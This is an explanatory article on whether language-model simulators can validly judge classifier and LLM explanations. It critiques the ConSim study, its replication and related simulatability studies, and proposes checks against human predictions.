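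The study compared five ways of extracting concepts, along with two baselines: treating each of the classifier's internal numbers as a concept, and giving no explanation. It ranked them by head-to-head wins, using Copeland's method. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below the no-explanation baseline. On a smaller set of tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro produced similar rankings.

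Explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. When the names were visible, the explanations made no discernible difference, which led the researchers to suspect that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. They also concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods in a similar order.

### A score of 0.7 without explanations

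Poché, who led the ConSim study, repeated it in September 2026 with a largely new team. They used six datasets and four small open models as simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The concept methods ranked broadly the same as before. The team then extended the test to word weights, such as those from LIME, and to free-text explanations.

One prompt contained no examples, no answers from the classifier and no explanations, only the task, the class names and the text to classify. On several datasets, simulators still matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers. To see why this is surprising, let $r$ be the share of the classifier's right answers that the simulator matches, and $e$ the share of its errors. With equal numbers of both,

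$$\text{score} = \frac{r + e}{2}$$

A simulator that always gives the correct answer matches all of the classifier's right answers and none of its errors, so it scores 0.5. For a score of 0.7, $r + e$ must be 1.4. Since $r$ can't be more than 1, $e$ must be at least 0.4, so the simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matches only 90% of the right answers, it must match half of the errors.

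The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it must have made many of the same errors for other reasons. Some texts may mislead both systems, as when a surgeon's biography reads like a physician's. In other cases, the dataset's label may be wrong, and both systems may have given the better answer. A high score can therefore occur because the simulator resembles the classifier.

On long film reviews, the simulators matched only 45 to 53% of the classifier's answers. But without examples, they gave the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so they were evidently judging the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's answers.

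Adding explanations changed the simulators' scores little. Concepts raised the scores of three simulators by about one to three percentage points, while word weights and free text had smaller effects or none. Llama's scores fell with every kind of explanation. Any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction in 77 to 90% of cases.

Explanations of very different quality could get the same score. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder's explanation for dentists included words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The explanation from singular value decomposition included only words that counted against that class, such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Qwen's average score was 0.712 with both methods.

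ConSim's ranking method makes it easy to miss how small these effects are. With class names visible, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other concept methods in 60 to 66% of matched comparisons, but its average advantage was only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

Either the explanations contained little that was useful, or the simulators made little use of them because classifying the texts directly was easier. Poché and colleagues favour the second account, since the same pattern appeared with three families of explanation and three simulators. They acknowledge that they can't rule out the first, and that their results don't prove the simulators made no use of the explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits their account, because a simulator has more to gain from an explanation when its own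 classification is uncertain. But scores without explanations were also lower on this dataset, which left more room for improvement.

Scores generally fell when the prompt told the simulators to reproduce the classifier's answer even if they disagreed with it.

### Naming the class beats every real method

Hiding the class names is supposed to stop a simulator from classifying the texts itself. To test this, Poché and colleagues added a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. The explanation for Class_0 is then "surgeon". The simulator can match the class names to the hidden labels and classify the texts itself, even though the explanation contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

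With Qwen as the simulator, this baseline beat every real concept method. It scored 2.2 percentage points more than the next best, the sparse autoencoder, and 13.8 more than no explanation. The sparse autoencoder therefore led no explanation by about 11.6 points. Much of that lead may have come from revealing the hidden names, since "teeth" and "dentistry" identify a class almost as clearly as "dentist" does. With the names visible, classes-as-concepts scored only 0.2 points more than no explanation, a difference that was not significant.

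This problem is hard to fix, because a classifier that recognises dentists probably relies on words such as "teeth". If so, a faithful explanation will contain those words and reveal the hidden name, and we can't tell from the score whether the words themselves or the name helped the simulator.

The replication has limits of its own. Its simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't write out any reasoning before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations. The models had also almost certainly met tasks like these in training. Besides a baseline that names the class, Poché and colleagues recommend:

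- including many of the classifier's errors
- using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting their results separately
- repeating the test on enough random samples and reporting the size of each gain along with its significance
- choosing new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

### Better results with predictions about new cases

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports larger benefits. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. Each model answered a question about the first case, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign, and explained its answer. Five simulators then predicted the model's answer for the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

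Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 36.5% across models. Averaged over the models, the gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has special knowledge of its own reasons, its own explanation should help more than the replacement.

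| Models | Normalised gain with own explanations (%) | With another model's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But 88 to 95% of the gain remained after the swap, so most of it came from reasons that another model could supply. Those reasons may still be accurate, because models trained on similar data may use similar criteria to assess patients.

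Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect explanation can't make them fully predictable. The researchers estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The gain with the explanations was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall. The main text includes no comparison with human predictions.

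### Explanations that fill in a missing passage

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a second study by Hong and Roth from June 2026, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions could not be answered from it. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair.

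Some explanations were free text, written before or after the answer. Others came from a program that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth put the most influential sentence or word into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote this evidence in more fluent English.

They repeated the test on Llama's explanations with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator. The table gives the gain in exactly matched answers and how often the two simulators made the same prediction.

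| Explanation of Llama's answer | Gain with GPT-5-mini (points) | Gain with DeepSeek-R1 (points) | Same prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 17.9 | 52.7 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 28.6 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 35.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35.2 |
| Evidence rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
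| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 31.9 |

These gains probably do not come from understanding Llama. Llama could read the passage, but the simulator prompts in the study's appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. Without an explanation, the simulator had to guess what the passage said. For a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, it predicted that Llama would say 1890. When given Llama's reasoning, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, the simulator correctly predicted that Llama would give no answer. Anyone with the passage could have noticed this mismatch without an explanation.

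This would also explain why a complete sentence helped much more than a single word or a paraphrase. Even sentences chosen at random raised GPT-5-mini's score by 4.5 points. The most influential sentence raised it much more, but that may be because it was more relevant to the second question, since many of SQuAD's unanswerable questions closely resemble answerable ones. When GPT-5-mini used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, its score also rose by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself.

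Hong and Roth also trained student models, which did receive the passage. Reasoning written before the answer was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the students' predictions. This is better evidence for such reasoning than the simulator's results, and it leaves in doubt whether the influential sentence helps.

For each kind of explanation, Hong and Roth then checked whether the students' gains correlated with the simulator's. The correlation was strongest for reasoning written before the answer, and weak or negative for the templates. Each correlation was calculated from only six values, from three models and two ways of scoring the same answers, so none is reliable. The study had no human judges, and they call it an open question how closely such simulators match human thinking.

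### What would make a simulator a valid substitute

To be useful in choosing explanations for people, a simulator should rank explanation methods as people do, make the same errors and respond in the same way to bad explanations, but it doesn't need to think like a person. Researchers can test the three similarities by giving people and simulators the same items.

The ranking should include a condition without explanations, because a simulator might put five methods in the right order but wrongly suggest that all of them help. ConSim's three simulators produced similar rankings, and GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ranked Llama's six kinds of explanation in the same order. The results therefore don't depend on one simulator, but language models may share habits that people don't have. ConSim cites De Bona and colleagues (2024), who found that simulators' results correlated highly with human performance.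 That is encouraging, but nobody in the ConSim study or its replication compared ConSim's own ranking with a human one.

A matching ranking can also hide disagreement about individual items. For the explanations that named the most influential sentence, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 40% of the time on whether Llama would answer the second question at all. If people and a simulator are each right about 80% of yes-or-no items, they will agree on 68% of them even if their errors are unrelated:

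$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Agreement has to be well above this level to show that simulators and people make the same errors. The available comparisons with people are discouraging. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, simulators and volunteers agreed on only about 60% of items, and Hase and colleagues found that most of the explanations that helped T5 did not help the researchers themselves. Researchers should also check whether explanations change people's and simulators' predictions on the same items, because similar average gains can come from different items.

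Deliberately bad explanations are useful for testing a simulator because researchers know in advance what is wrong with them. Such an explanation can highlight random words, be copied from another item, argue for an answer the model didn't give, or just name the class. Some of these will fool people, and the same ones should fool a valid simulator about as often.

The evidence so far is mixed and covers only simulators. GPT-5-mini distinguished influential sentences from random ones, but Qwen scored the same with a clear description of dentists as with a nearly useless one. Classes-as-concepts shows that an explanation can score well with a simulator without giving any of the classifier's reasons. GPT-5-mini's gain also fell by almost half when the template quoted the same sentence and then named one important word. Human readers seem unlikely to react so strongly to this addition, but the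 study did not test it on them.

A basic check of the simulator against people can be inexpensive. With 100 items, six conditions and three people per item in each condition, researchers need 1,800 human predictions. These cost $360 if each takes a minute and people are paid $12 an hour, though people who first have to study examples will need more time. If the simulator passes, researchers can use it to screen many more explanations of the same kind on the same task. They would need to repeat the check for a different task or a new version of the simulator.
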